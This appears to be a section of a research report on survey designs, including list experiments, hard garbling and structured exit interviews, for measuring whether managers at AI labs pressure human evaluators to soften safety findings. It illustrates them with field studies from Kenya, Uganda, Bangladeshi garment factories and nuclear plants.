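A truthful count sometimes reveals the answer. An evaluator who answers "five" has reported a request to soften a finding, and one who answers "zero" has denied it. Answering "five" is riskier for someone who fears a manager, so evaluators to whom all five statements apply have a reason to say "four".

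This happened in a survey after Kenya's 2007 election, which Blair and colleagues use as their example. One version of the long list ended with "You received money from a party or politician", and 12 of the 653 people who heard it answered "five". The average count was 1.73 on the short list and 1.93 on this one, so about 20% had received money. The direct question gave a similar figure. Another version ended with having voted for someone *because* of the money, and its list estimate of about 23% was clearly higher than the direct one.

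Kenyans were apparently willing to say that someone had tried to buy their vote, but not that the attempt had worked. If evaluators are like them, a lab needs to mask the question about signing off early more than the question about receiving a request. The analogy is imperfect because an evaluator who reports a request may be accusing their boss. The Kenyan figures are also noisy, since the true share for the second statement can't really be higher than the share for the first when nobody can sell a vote without receiving something for it.

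A list experiment also hides answers only from other people, so it doesn't help with evaluators who are reluctant to admit to themselves that they gave in to pressure.

### Choosing the ordinary statements

Most of the design rules are meant to keep people away from the revealing counts. Rinken and colleagues give the usual rule for choosing four ordinary statements: one that is true of nearly everyone, one that is true of hardly anyone, and two that exclude each other. In the evaluators' list, the meal statement is true of nearly everyone, the paper note statement is true of hardly anyone, and the morning and evening statements exclude each other.

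Two of the ordinary statements should usually conflict, but not always. If they could never both be true, nobody could truthfully count more than three ordinary statements, and a "four" on the long list would reveal that the respondent had counted the sensitive statement, just as a "five" does.

Bursztyn and colleagues recommend listing three to five statements in random order, giving respondents a practice example, and doing a trial run to find misunderstandings. They also advise choosing neutral statements from the same area of life as the sensitive one, because the sensitive statement would stand out among remarks about pets and holidays. In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan asked about voting and, for similar reasons, listed only election-related activities. They recognised the risk that several questions about elections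 might make a non-voter more uneasy.

Unlike a pollster, a lab has calendars, badge readers and computer logs that record much of what its staff do. If the ordinary statements were "I attended a launch meeting" and "I worked at a weekend", a manager could look up the true answers, subtract them from the evaluator's count and see whether anything was left over. The ordinary statements should be about things that only the evaluator knows, such as when they did their best work.

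Precision also conflicts with privacy. The estimate is more precise if people's ordinary counts vary little. But if nearly everyone on a team has two ordinary statements to report, an answer of "three" on the long list strongly suggests that the person counted the sensitive statement.

Miller's double list improves precision without making the ordinary counts more predictable. Everyone answers two lists with different ordinary statements. Half the evaluators see the sensitive statement on list A and half see it on list B, so everyone considers it once. The researcher averages the differences from the two lists, which roughly halves the variance. For 300 evaluators, the standard error falls from about 11 percentage points to about 7.5, slightly below the 8.6 points for Warner's die.

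The two lists should also give the same prevalence, apart from chance differences, because they ask about the same thing. *Sex, lies, and measurement* (2021) proposes such internal consistency checks as a cheap addition to a survey. In two studies of sexual and reproductive health in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, checks on lists and randomized response suggested that many people had not followed the instructions. The checks did not show what kind of people these were, so a researcher could not have excluded a careless group.

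### The cost in precision

Blair and colleagues give the variance of a single list, with half the sample in each group, as

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1),

where N is the number of respondents, V is the variance of the ordinary counts, and C is the covariance between the ordinary count and the sensitive answer, which is positive if people with high ordinary counts are also likelier to have the sensitive experience. In the lists they collected, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. If the true prevalence is 50%, the three terms in the brackets are 0.25, 3.0 and 0.1. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty therefore comes from statements that the researcher has no interest in.

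With 2,000 respondents, the list experiment has a standard error of 4.09 percentage points, compared with 1.10 points for a direct question with a bias of 10 points. The list's variance is about 14 times as large, so it would need about 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question is with 2,000.

A precise estimate can still be wrong, so Blair and colleagues compare the methods by root mean square error, the square root of (bias² + standard error²). A list that works as intended has no bias, so it does better only when the direct question's bias is large enough to outweigh the list's larger standard error. The table applies their formula to four sample sizes, assuming a true prevalence of 50%.

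| Respondents | Standard error, list (points) | Standard error, direct question (points) | Bias above which the list is closer to the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 28,000 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects the original article's threshold for 1,000 people from 5.5 points to 5.6. None of its eleven corrections affects the 14-fold difference in variance or changes the article's conclusions.

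Suppose that 30% of 300 evaluators have received a request to soften a finding. A single list would be the better choice only if more than a third of those 90 would not report the request when asked directly. For a team of 40, the list's standard error would be about 29 percentage points.

Other uses of a list need even larger samples. A researcher might want to prove that people lie when asked directly, by showing that the list gives a higher figure. With 1,000 respondents, the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting this bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Comparing two groups is harder still, since even with 2,000 respondents in all, the prevalence in the groups must differ by more than 20 points. An AI lab could not use a list to find out which of two evaluation teams was under more pressure, unless the difference was so large that people would probably already know about it.

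Researchers can recover some precision by also asking everyone the sensitive question directly, accepting each "yes", and using the list only for the people who said "no". If 8% of a team admit to something directly and the list gives an estimate of 15% among the rest, the combined estimate is 8% + (92% × 15%), or about 22%. In the applications that Blair and colleagues cite, this method reduced the variance by 12% to 50%.

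The combined method assumes that nobody falsely says "yes" to the direct question. At an AI lab, an evaluator who wants to stop a launch might invent a request, while a colleague who fears a manager might hide a real one. Hatz and Randahl simulated groups with such opposite biases and found that estimates combining the direct question and the list were generally too high. The biases can also cancel out. If ten evaluators hide a request and ten others invent one, the direct question gives the right total, and comparing it with the list would wrongly suggest that everyone had told the truth.

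### Thirty years of lists

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted by the end of 2017, and found 487. In 264 of them, they could compare the list with a direct question on which the researchers expected people to hide or exaggerate something. On average, the direct question gave a figure 3.5 points lower than the list when the researchers expected people to hide something, and 12 points higher when they expected exaggeration.

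The bias varies widely around the average, depending on the topic. Direct questions understated both vote buying and opposition to authoritarian regimes by about 8 points, and overstated support for such regimes by 14. The bias in a new study could also be far from the average. Under their model, 95% of true biases for things people are supposed to hide should fall between an understatement of 26 points and an overstatement of 19.

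When asked directly, citizens of authoritarian states underreport their opposition by about 8 percentage points. If evaluators underreported pressure by as much, a lab would need to survey about 500 evaluators before a single list experiment did better than a direct question. Many published list experiments were also too small. In 98 of the 264 studies, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

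Few list experiments seem to have covered auditors, clinicians, engineers or researchers. Blair and colleagues report separate averages by subject, but none of those subjects concerns professional conduct. The closest study they mention examined political pressure on Russian employees, who may have answered with their employer in mind. The best indirect evidence on premature sign-off still comes from randomized response studies of auditors and accountants.

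Blair and colleagues also point out that some forms of protection add no noise. Researchers have let respondents put their answers in a ballot box, or played them questions through headphones so bystanders could not follow. These methods hide an answer from people in the room, but someone with the full records may be able to link it to a name later. An outside holder of the records can protect evaluators similarly, without the loss of precision, if the evaluators trust it to keep the records from their employer.

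### Lists checked against the truth

These comparisons measure dishonesty only if the list estimates are accurate. That is hard to check because a count doesn't show which items a person meant. Researchers with official records can check the estimates by calculating them separately for respondents who did the act and those who didn't. Among those who didn't, the long and short lists should have the same average. If the long list's average is 0.08 higher, the method is counting 8% of them as having done it.

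Bursztyn and colleagues knew of only two projects that had checked lists in this way by May 2025. For *Lies in disguise*, Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025) surveyed 3,383 businesses in Kampala, Uganda, in two rounds and matched the answers to the records of two tax authorities. They tried to interview the person who knew most about each firm's taxes and succeeded in 87% of cases. Their survey plan, *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda* (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent, 2023), covered national tax filing and the city's trade licence.

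Kuhn and Vivyan used marked electoral rolls, which show who voted, to check answers to lists about voting in the 2017 elections in New Zealand and London. They could match almost all of the 3,455 New Zealand respondents to the rolls, and had definite records for 2,595 of the 3,189 London respondents.

The table gives the results as Bursztyn and colleagues report them.

| | Tax evasion, Uganda | Not voting, London | Not voting, New Zealand |
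|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 43% | 13% | 6% |
| Direct question: estimate | 9% | 10% | 4% |
| List: estimate | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Direct question: innocent people counted as guilty | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| List: innocent people counted as guilty | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Direct question: guilty people missed | 85% | 27% | 29% |
| List: guilty people missed | 75% | 43% | 39% |

In London, the list's total was misleadingly accurate because its errors happened to cancel out. It put non-voters at 14%, closer to the true 13% than the direct question's 10%, so a researcher without the electoral rolls would have preferred the list. But the list missed more of the real non-voters than the direct question did, and about half the people it counted as non-voters had voted.

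The false positive rate in the Ugandan study is the share of tax-compliant firms that a method wrongly counts as evaders. In their main text, Bursztyn and colleagues put it at about 18% for the list and 5% for the direct question. A footnote there describes the rate as a share of the firms that reported evasion. Their appendix gives 16% for the list, as a share of compliant firms. The appendix version fits the study's other results and matches the definition Markhof and colleagues use.

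Out of 1,000 such firms, 430 would be evaders and 570 would be compliant. The direct question would identify about 65 of the evaders and wrongly count about 29 compliant firms as evaders. The list would identify about 108 evaders and wrongly count about 91 compliant firms. The list would therefore identify 43 more evaders but misclassify 62 more compliant firms, so the share of firms it classifies correctly is about the same (59%, against 60% for the direct question). Markhof and colleagues concluded that the formats they tested produced very different estimates but were almost equally accurate.

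Kuhn and Vivyan argue that lists should do better than direct questions when more people have done the act and more of them deny it. Tax evasion in Kampala met both conditions, but the list classified firms no more accurately than direct questions did. Its estimate of total evasion was closer to the truth, but nearly half of the firms that contributed to that estimate were compliant.

Careless answers probably explain much of this. The possible answers to a list of four statements run from zero to four, so someone who picks a number at random will average 2, and on a list of five they will average 2.5. The difference is 0.5, so random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, just as they do in the crosswise model. People who always say "two", however long the list, pull the estimate towards zero. A researcher who doesn't know which habit is more common can't tell whether the estimate is too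 high or too low.

Other experiments support this explanation. Kuhn and Vivyan cite work by Riambau and Ostwald, who added statements that were true of nobody in the sample and still got estimates significantly above zero. They also cite Kramon and Weghorst, who asked the same people about harmless subjects both directly and with a list. The count differed from the sum of the direct answers in 60% of cases, and this happened more often among people who struggled with numbers and reading.

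AI evaluators may give wrong counts even though they can easily add up to five. Kuhn and Vivyan's respondents were relatively well educated, and in London they found evidence that many errors came from people who gave a plausible number without working through the list. A busy evaluator could easily do the same. In Kampala, a small increase in task complexity caused a large increase in errors.

The usual statistical checks may not reveal the problem. Blair and colleagues could test 166 lists for signs that the added statement had changed the other answers, and 160 passed. But Kuhn and Vivyan's lists also looked sound on standard checks, and Markhof and colleagues found such checks unreliable. A more direct test is to give another random group a fifth statement that is certainly false, such as "I evaluated this model on the Moon", and see whether the estimate is zero. However, with 150 evaluators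 in each group, that test would have a standard error of more than 10 percentage points, so it could miss even a serious problem.

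## Hard garbling: recording some answers as complaints by design

Randomized response and list experiments both rely on the respondent to mask her own answer. If she ignores the die or leaves a statement out of her count, nobody will know. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that because of this freedom, randomized response should in theory achieve nothing where a manager may retaliate. They study an alternative called hard garbling, which masks answers as they are recorded, so the masking doesn't depend on the respondent.

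### How the die stops protecting people

Suppose one manager has asked ten of 100 evaluators to soften a finding. In a survey about such requests, each evaluator rolls a ten-sided die. Anyone who rolls a 1 or 2 has to say "yes", and everyone else answers honestly. If they all follow the rules, about 28 will say "yes": the ten plus about a fifth of the other 90. A manager who obtains the file and assumes that any one of those 28 was reporting a real request has only about a 36% chance of being right.

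But an evaluator with nothing to report has no reason to risk giving a forced "yes". If all 90 say "no", the manager can be certain that every remaining "yes" was meant. The ten can anticipate this, so they face the same choice as under a direct question, which is to accuse the manager openly or keep quiet. Chassang and Zehnder therefore describe the two formats as strategically equivalent.

Lists have a similar weakness. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a high count incriminates a manager, someone may tell employees to always give the smallest plausible number.

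### Why automatic complaints keep working

Under hard garbling, the system records every "yes" as a "yes" and changes a share g of the "no" answers to "yes". With g at 20%, the file on the same 100 evaluators again contains about 28 complaints, of which ten are real. If those ten evaluators are all too afraid to complain and answer "no", the file still contains about 20. The system adds these complaints itself, so evaluators can't prevent them by disobeying instructions, and the first evaluator who dares to complain is recorded alongside about 20 others.

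If q is the share of people who intend to say "yes", the chance that a recorded "yes" was intended is

q / [q + g(1 − q)].

With g at 20%, the chance that someone recorded as complaining actually complained is 36% when a tenth of the team complains and 5% when one person in a hundred does. Under a direct question, it is 100% in both cases. Hard garbling therefore protects people who complain more when fewer of them are willing to do so.

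It also makes silence less safe. An evaluator who says "no" still has a one-in-five chance of appearing in the file as a complainant, so keeping quiet avoids only four-fifths of the risk. In the model that Boudreau and colleagues use, someone with a real complaint reports it if

B + (1 − g)(S − pK) ≥ 0,

where B is the satisfaction of having acted, S is the good that a recorded complaint may do, p is the chance she assigns to a leak, and K is the cost of retaliation, which rises with the chance that her "yes" was intended. Suppose B and S are each worth 1, she thinks a leak is as likely as not, and K is ten times the chance that her "yes" was intended. Under a direct question the sum is 1 + (1 − 5), or −3, and she stays silent. With 20% garbling and a tenth of the team complaining, K falls to about 3.6 and the sum is 1 + 0.8 × (1 − 1.8), or about 0.4, so she reports.

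### Students in the laboratory

Chassang and Zehnder tested the theory in 2015 on 720 undergraduates, mostly from universities in and around Lausanne. They ran 36 sessions of about 90 minutes, and participants earned about 37 Swiss francs on average. As predicted, hard garbling produced more informative reports than direct questions did.

Two other predictions failed. Randomized response worked much better than predicted, and some participants made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimates of how much each format changed reporting. In their 2019 draft, Chassang and Zehnder could explain both results with a standard model of players who reason imperfectly. In further sessions where participants could learn from other people's experience, behaviour moved towards the theory's prediction.

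This may help explain why randomized response has sometimes done well in one-off surveys of strangers, who have no chance to learn that disobeying is safer. Evaluators who answer the same survey every few months and discuss it with each other are more like the participants in the later sessions. Still, the students risked only small sums, and a laboratory game can't reproduce the fear of losing a job.

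### Estimating the true share

Since the system's operator knows g, the correction is simple:

estimated share = (recorded "yes" rate − g) / (1 − g).

For the 100 evaluators, it gives (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10%.

The estimate's precision depends on how the system picks which answers to record as "yes" automatically. Independent garbling draws a separate lot for each respondent. With 300 respondents and g at 20%, it picks 60 on average but could easily pick 53 or 67, and the researcher can't tell an extra seven from real complaints. Blocked garbling picks exactly 60, so the only randomness left is in how many of those 60 would have said "yes" anyway.

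The table compares the two for 300 respondents who all answer honestly.

| Format | Standard error if 5% are affected (points) | Standard error if 30% are affected (points) | Chance that a recorded "yes" was intended (5% / 30% affected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.3 | 2.6 | 100% / 100% |
| Hard garbling, blocked, g = 20% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 21% / 68% |
| Hard garbling, independent, g = 20% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 21% / 68% |

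Blocking makes hard garbling almost as precise as a direct question, and it helps most when few people are affected. In the 30% case, the forced-answer dice used in the Dutch benefits survey would give a standard error of 3.8 points, with about the same protection.

Blocking can weaken or strengthen privacy, depending on what a manager might see. If the system picks exactly two people in every team of ten, and a team's file shows three complaints, at least one must be real. Boudreau and colleagues therefore suggest independent garbling where leaks are a serious danger. But independent garbling will pick nobody in about 11% of teams of ten, and a lone complainant there would have no false complaints as cover. For this reason, Safely Report's *Garbling*, the documentation for an open-source survey program, counts the guaranteed minimum as a privacy advantage of blocking. A lab that needs only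 an overall rate could fix the total across all its evaluators and leave the number in each team to chance.

### Two garment factories in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues used hard garbling outside the laboratory. A clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh with more than 25,000 workers wanted to know how supervisors treated them, and let the researchers survey workers at two of its plants. Earlier data suggested that workers might conceal harassment. In a survey of garment workers in their communities, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment at work, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

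Interviewers from a university institute telephoned workers outside working hours, at a time when they could talk in private. They tried to recruit 3,578 people and surveyed 2,245, or 63%. Most of the others never answered, probably because the company's phone numbers were out of date. Of those who answered, 96% agreed to take part. Four-fifths of the respondents were women, and respondents averaged less than seven years of schooling.

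Each worker answered three questions about whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The interviewer listed specific acts for each, and the worker gave a single "yes" or "no" without revealing which act it was. The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of three features:

- a direct question, or hard garbling with g at 20%;
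- no extra small talk, or a short or long conversation about family and hobbies to build rapport;
- questions about the worker's production team and supervisor, or no such questions.

The researchers sorted workers into blocks by team and sex and assigned an automatic "yes" to two in every ten. The procedure depended on interviewers entering each answer as a code, and one interviewer did not follow it. The researchers dropped that person's 101 interviews and one with a worker under 18, which left 2,143.

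| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question with no other changes | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase due to garbling | 4.5 points (45%) | 4.4 points (290%) | 4.8 points (271%) |
| All workers asked directly | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| All workers asked with garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Teams with at least one victim | 72% | 25% | 40% |
| Teams with at least two victims | 11% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

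All three increases were statistically significant. The percentage increases for physical and sexual harassment look large because so few workers reported either when asked directly. In percentage points, garbling raised reporting by about the same amount for each type.

Workers had reported even fewer cases through the company's own complaint channels. Judging by what they told the interviewers, about 3.7% had reported threats, 1% physical harassment and 1.9% sexual harassment. The garbled survey found about four times as many cases of threats and sexual harassment as those channels had, and nearly six times as many of physical harassment.

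Rapport-building had no significant effect overall. It may have made women more willing to report sexual harassment and men less willing, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Dropping the questions about teams and supervisors had no clear effect either, although there was a marginally significant rise in reports of physical harassment. Garbling seemed to work better when combined with the other two measures, but only the result for threats was statistically significant.

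Garbling raised the share of men reporting threats by about 12 points, from 19%, and the share of women by less than 3 points, from 8%. Men made up only a fifth of the sample, and for the other two types of harassment the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

### Which teams had a problem

Garbled answers can also show how complaints are spread across teams. Suppose the survey covers seven people in each team and uses independent garbling at 20%. A team with no real complaints has a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of showing none in the file. If 10.5% of teams show none, about half of all teams must have no real complaints. The same reasoning gives the share of teams with one complaint, two complaints and so on. Boudreau and colleagues derived the equivalent calculation for blocked garbling and applied it to 112 teams.

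In 72% of the teams, at least one surveyed worker reported threats. But where one worker did, there was only a 17% chance that a second did too. The corresponding figures were 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. Because most teams were affected, the company could not solve the problem by dismissing a few supervisors. If it had investigated only when two people complained, it would have missed most of the affected teams. *Secure Survey Design as a Tool for Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, González-Torres and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting with the teams that have the most victims, in the hope that this warns the other supervisors.

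The finding that victims were isolated is weaker than the finding that harassment was widespread. The calculation used about seven workers from a typical team of more than 50, so a worker who seemed to be the only victim may have had many fellow victims outside the sample. The estimate that 11% of teams had at least two victims of threats is also oddly low. If each of the seven workers had an independent 13.5% chance of being threatened, the share would be about 24%. Supervisors may have singled out one worker at a time, or the estimates may be off. The study therefore doesn't establish that pressured evaluators in a lab are usually alone.

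### Did garbling produce more honesty?

Nobody knows how many of these workers had actually been harassed by their supervisors. Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody invented a complaint, so they treat every increase in reporting as an improvement. But the crosswise model and list experiments can produce higher figures simply because people make mistakes. The increase of four to five points on all three questions could also have occurred if about one worker in twenty wrongly said "yes" under garbling.

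Before the sensitive questions, the researchers tested whether workers understood the garbling, and 8.8% got at least one of two answers wrong. These workers reported slightly more harassment than the others. But when the researchers counted all of them as having said "no", garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points, so the kind of confusion this test can detect explains only a small part of the effect.

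Malice was another possibility, because a worker hoping for promotion could use the cover of garbling to damage a supervisor. If this were common, garbling should have had more effect on workers with at least eight years of schooling, which the factories usually require for promotion. The researchers found no such consistent pattern.

Reassurance is harder to rule out as an explanation. Interviewers promised everyone confidentiality, but they told only the garbling group that "our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue". Some workers may have believed that sentence without considering how garbling protected them. If the sentence had made workers more trusting in general, the garbling group should also have been more likely to say "yes" to another sensitive question, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, which interviewers asked everyone directly. They were not,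 though Boudreau and colleagues accept that this does not settle the matter.

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a larger trial, with 5,377 workers in three to five factories that supply an international clothing company. A third would answer directly, a third with garbling at 20%, and a third with garbling at 1%. If 5% of workers complain, a recorded "yes" has a 21% chance of being the worker's real answer with 20% garbling and an 84% chance with 1% garbling. If workers understand the protection and care how much of it they get, more of them should complain at the 20% rate.

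The researchers say equal results might mean that workers value even a little deniability. But such results would be difficult to interpret, because interviewers in both garbling groups promise that nobody else will ever be able to know that a worker said "yes". This promise is exaggerated at 1%, and it could raise reporting by itself. Asking whether an accident has killed anyone at the worker's factory is a better test of accuracy, since the answers can be roughly checked against newspaper reports. If garbling raises the number of "yes" answers to this question, some of the other complaints it produces are probably false positives too.

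According to the plan, hard garbling also significantly raised reports of all three types of harassment in a separate community survey and in a pilot experiment. These replications are encouraging, but they come from the same researchers, country and industry. Interviews for the larger trial were due to end in early 2026. The trial's registry entry, last updated in January 2026, lists it as "in development" and includes no results (Boudreau, 2026).

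### What a recorded complaint can justify

At the rates found in the two plants, there was a 29% chance that the respondent had meant to make a recorded complaint of sexual harassment. The chance was 23% for physical harassment and 44% for threats. An employer who punished a supervisor over one such record would usually be acting on a complaint the respondent had not meant to make.

VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests milder responses, such as sending the manager on a course, making the next annual review more thorough, or moving the worker to another team. Dismissal would need a separate investigation. The article adds that everyone in the organisation must know that the records work this way. An AI lab could similarly have a second team repeat an evaluation, which does no harm to an innocent manager and might uncover a softened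 finding.

Stronger responses to complaints also give people more reason to lie. A malicious evaluator gains little from sending a manager on a course, but could gain a lot if recorded complaints affected promotions. In the garment study, a complaint only changed a total that went to senior management, so the study does not show how people behave when more depends on their answers. Boudreau and colleagues draw on earlier theory to recommend starting with weak responses, garbling enough for people to start complaining, and only then strengthening the responses while keeping the garbling the same.

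Garbling also burdens people who say "no", because it records a fifth of them as accusers. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that this hurt the garment workers. Those in the garbling group were as likely as the others to take part in a second survey two weeks later, and their mental health and job satisfaction were no worse. An evaluator might still be harmed if their manager misunderstands the file.

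The protection also weakens if the employer can link someone's answers over time. An evaluator who complains in each of four surveys will have four recorded complaints, while one who never complains has only a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance of the same record if the system makes a new random draw each time, so four recorded complaints in a row almost prove that the evaluator really complained. Several questions in one survey create the same problem if the same people would say "yes" to all of them. Anyone who runs garbled surveys regularly should avoid linking people's answers from one round to the next.

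### Trusting the system

Respondents have to trust that hard garbling is carried out as promised, whereas with randomized response they can see the die for themselves. Boudreau and colleagues concede that randomized response may be the better choice for a one-off survey by an organisation respondents have little reason to trust. Hard garbling suits a long relationship, in which an independent body can earn a reputation for keeping its promises.

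The program Safely Report makes the method easier to copy. The operator sets the garbling probability, such as 40%, and chooses whether to garble responses independently or in blocks. A block can cover all respondents or a smaller group, such as a team.

Evaluators at an AI lab could read the program's code, but they couldn't confirm that the company's server was running that code, or that nobody was storing the answers before the program garbled them. Blocked garbling may also expose real complaints. If the system chooses in advance who gets an automatic "yes", anyone with both that list and the results can pick out the real complaints, because a "yes" from someone who isn't on the list must be genuine. An outside holder should therefore run the system and keep only the number of automatic answers once the survey is over.

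### From garment workers to engineers

Most of the garment workers understood the explanation despite having little schooling, so AI evaluators should understand it too, though they may be slower to believe it. The workers spoke to an interviewer from outside the company, so their results don't show how well the method would work if a lab replaced the interviewer with a form on its own network.

Of the three types of harassment, threats are the closest to pressure on an evaluator, since the question covered supervisors who threatened harm if workers did not meet their demands. Garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, a much smaller proportional increase than for sexual harassment, which carries more stigma. If requests to soften a finding carry little stigma and evaluators stay silent mainly out of fear, 45% may be a better guide than 290%. This is still a guess, because evaluators and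 garment workers differ in how easily they can find another job and how their managers can punish them.

Premature sign-off is further from what the study measured, because the garment workers reported what someone had done to them, whereas an evaluator who signed off early would be admitting to something she did herself. Garbling can hide that admission from a manager, but she would still have to admit it to herself.

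Hard garbling in this form also works only for yes-or-no questions, which can draw fewer admissions than a scale that includes "once or twice". A lab could recover some of those admissions by asking whether something had happened "at least once", but it would not learn how often it had happened.

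## Exit interviews and interviews by outsiders

A garbled survey might show that managers asked roughly ten of 100 evaluators to soften a finding, but not who asked, which finding it was, or whether the wording changed afterwards. An interviewer can ask for these details. An evaluator might say that a director objected to a draft on Tuesday, that a paragraph had been removed by Thursday, and that both versions are still in the team's shared folder, where someone can compare them.

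An evaluator who gives an interview loses anonymity, because the interviewer knows who is talking. This is less dangerous if the interview takes place after the evaluator resigns or if someone from outside the company asks the questions.

### What makes an interview structured

In an ordinary exit interview, someone from the personnel department asks a leaver how things went and writes down whatever seems important. One interviewer may ask about test results and another about the commute, so nobody can compare the answers. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every leaver the same questions in the same order. General questions come first, because an early question about pressure would influence the later answers. The interviewer can ask for more detail only with prepared prompts such as "What happened next?"

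To analyze the interviewer's notes, researchers need a coding scheme, a list of categories that they define before the first interview. For each incident, a coder might record whether someone asked for a change, who asked, whether they gave a technical reason, whether the finding changed, and whether a document could confirm the account. Several people may describe the same incident, as with survey answers about colleagues, so the coders should count incidents, not interviews.

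Two people should code the notes separately, because a single coder may see pressure everywhere or nowhere. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders read 20 interviews, each finds pressure in six, and they agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%. Coders who each picked six interviews at random would agree on 58% on average (0.3² + 0.7²), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76.

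Coders find it easier to agree on one of a person's reasons for leaving than on all of them. In *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, Campion (1991) had two analysts classify the reasons that former employees of a university gave for leaving. The analysts agreed on at least one reason for 92% of the former employees, but on the full set of reasons for only 70%. They settled their differences by discussion.

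The interviewer should also be outside the chain of command, so that nobody who wants the launch can influence the interviewer's pay or promotion. A personnel officer doesn't manage the evaluators, but works for the same executives and may own shares in the same company. An outside organization could do the interviews, keep the records and pass on only the coded results.

### Questions for a departing evaluator

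A short schedule might run as follows:

1. Which evaluations did you work on in your last year here, and which did you sign off?
2. Take the most recent one. What happened between the first test plan and the release decision?
3. How did the final report differ from your first draft? Who asked for each change, and what reason did they give?
4. Was any required work unfinished when you or anyone else signed off?
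5. Did you have a concern about a result that you never raised, or that you raised and then dropped? Why?
6. Did anyone ask you to make a result sound more serious than you thought it was?
7. Who else saw these events, and which drafts, messages or logs would show them?
8. Who may know that you told us this, and may we contact you again in a year?

The second question lets leavers tell the story in their own order before anyone suggests that something went wrong. The fifth is the most important for safety, because a concern that nobody recorded may apply to a model that is already in use. For the seventh, the interviewer should ask where the documents are, not for copies, because a leaver who takes confidential files home could be sued.

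### How honest leavers are

Most research on exit interviews is about why people resign, and it gives little reason to trust what they say on their last day. In a 1985 comparison by Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso, 38% of departing employees cited pay and benefits as their reason for leaving, and 4% blamed their supervisor. When they were asked again 18 months later, 12% cited pay and benefits, and 24% blamed their supervisor.

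Campion found a similar gap at the university, where supervisors chose one reason for each departure on a form. Three to 15 months after people left, Campion sent questionnaires to them and their former supervisors. All three sources were available for 278 departures. Dissatisfaction with supervision made up 0.4% of the reasons on the forms, or a single case, and 9.5% of the reasons the leavers gave. Because leavers could give several reasons, the second figure is about 44 mentions, which means that about 16% of the leavers complained about supervision.

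This comparison is between what supervisors wrote on the forms, which were not exit interviews, and what leavers later said. Supervisors who ticked "dissatisfied with supervision" also had to explain why, which gave them another reason to tick something else. Campion's questionnaire promised supervisors that nobody else would see their individual answers. In it, they cited poor working conditions more often than they had on the forms (4.1% of reasons, up from 0.4%), but they still almost never mentioned supervision.

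The leavers' questionnaire gave respondents little protection, since it was not anonymous and two of the university's directors had signed it. The researchers also left out 35 sensitive cases, including some dismissals, where complaints about a supervisor might have been more common. The true gap may therefore have been larger. But people who have left can come to blame an old boss more than they did at the time, and neither study had an independent record of why people really left.

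A lab should interview leavers twice. The first interview, in the final week, should cover unreported dangers, which can't wait. The second, six to 18 months later, should cover questions about managers, when the leaver has a new job and less to fear. The second can't replace the first, because by then some memories will have faded and a model with unreported dangers may have been on sale for a year.

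Exit interviews can't establish the rate of pressure across a whole team, even if everyone who leaves answers honestly. Suppose that eight people leave a team of 40 in a year, and that managers had pressured four of those eight but only three of the 32 who stayed. The exit interviews would give a rate of 50%, but the rate for the whole team is about 18%. Exit interviews can also understate the rate if evaluators who give in to pressure win promotions and stay, while those who leave mostly do so for better pay elsewhere.

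### Nuclear plants and departing auditors

Nuclear operators use exit interviews for the narrower purpose of finding unreported safety problems. Many American plants have an employee concerns programme, an office outside line management that takes reports about safety. Its staff commonly ask departing employees and contractors whether they know of a safety problem that they haven't reported. This is useful at plants because large numbers of contractors come for a few weeks of maintenance and then leave, taking what they know with them. The question is more about the equipment and the work than about anyone's conduct, so a worker can answer it without accusing a manager.

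In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owned several reactors, went further and hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Company, to interview workers at its unfinished Watts Bar plant in confidence. The workers raised thousands of concerns, which is strong evidence that the ordinary channels had missed a great deal. The number of concerns doesn't measure how unsafe the plant was, since some concerns turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. The authority then had to investigate them all, which a lab should consider before it asks such an open question.

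American nuclear employers are not allowed to make agreements that would discourage employees from taking safety information to the regulator, so a worker can still report safety concerns to it after an exit interview.

Auditing has a public version of the exit interview, though it applies to firms, not individual auditors. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must disclose serious disagreements from roughly the previous two years over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, even if the two sides resolved them. It must then ask the departing firm for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and publish the letter. A lab could give a departing head of evaluations the same right of reply. But a single employee doesn't have the other clients and lawyers that an audit firm has. The letter also won't mention a junior auditor who gave in to pressure.

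### What silences people who leave AI labs

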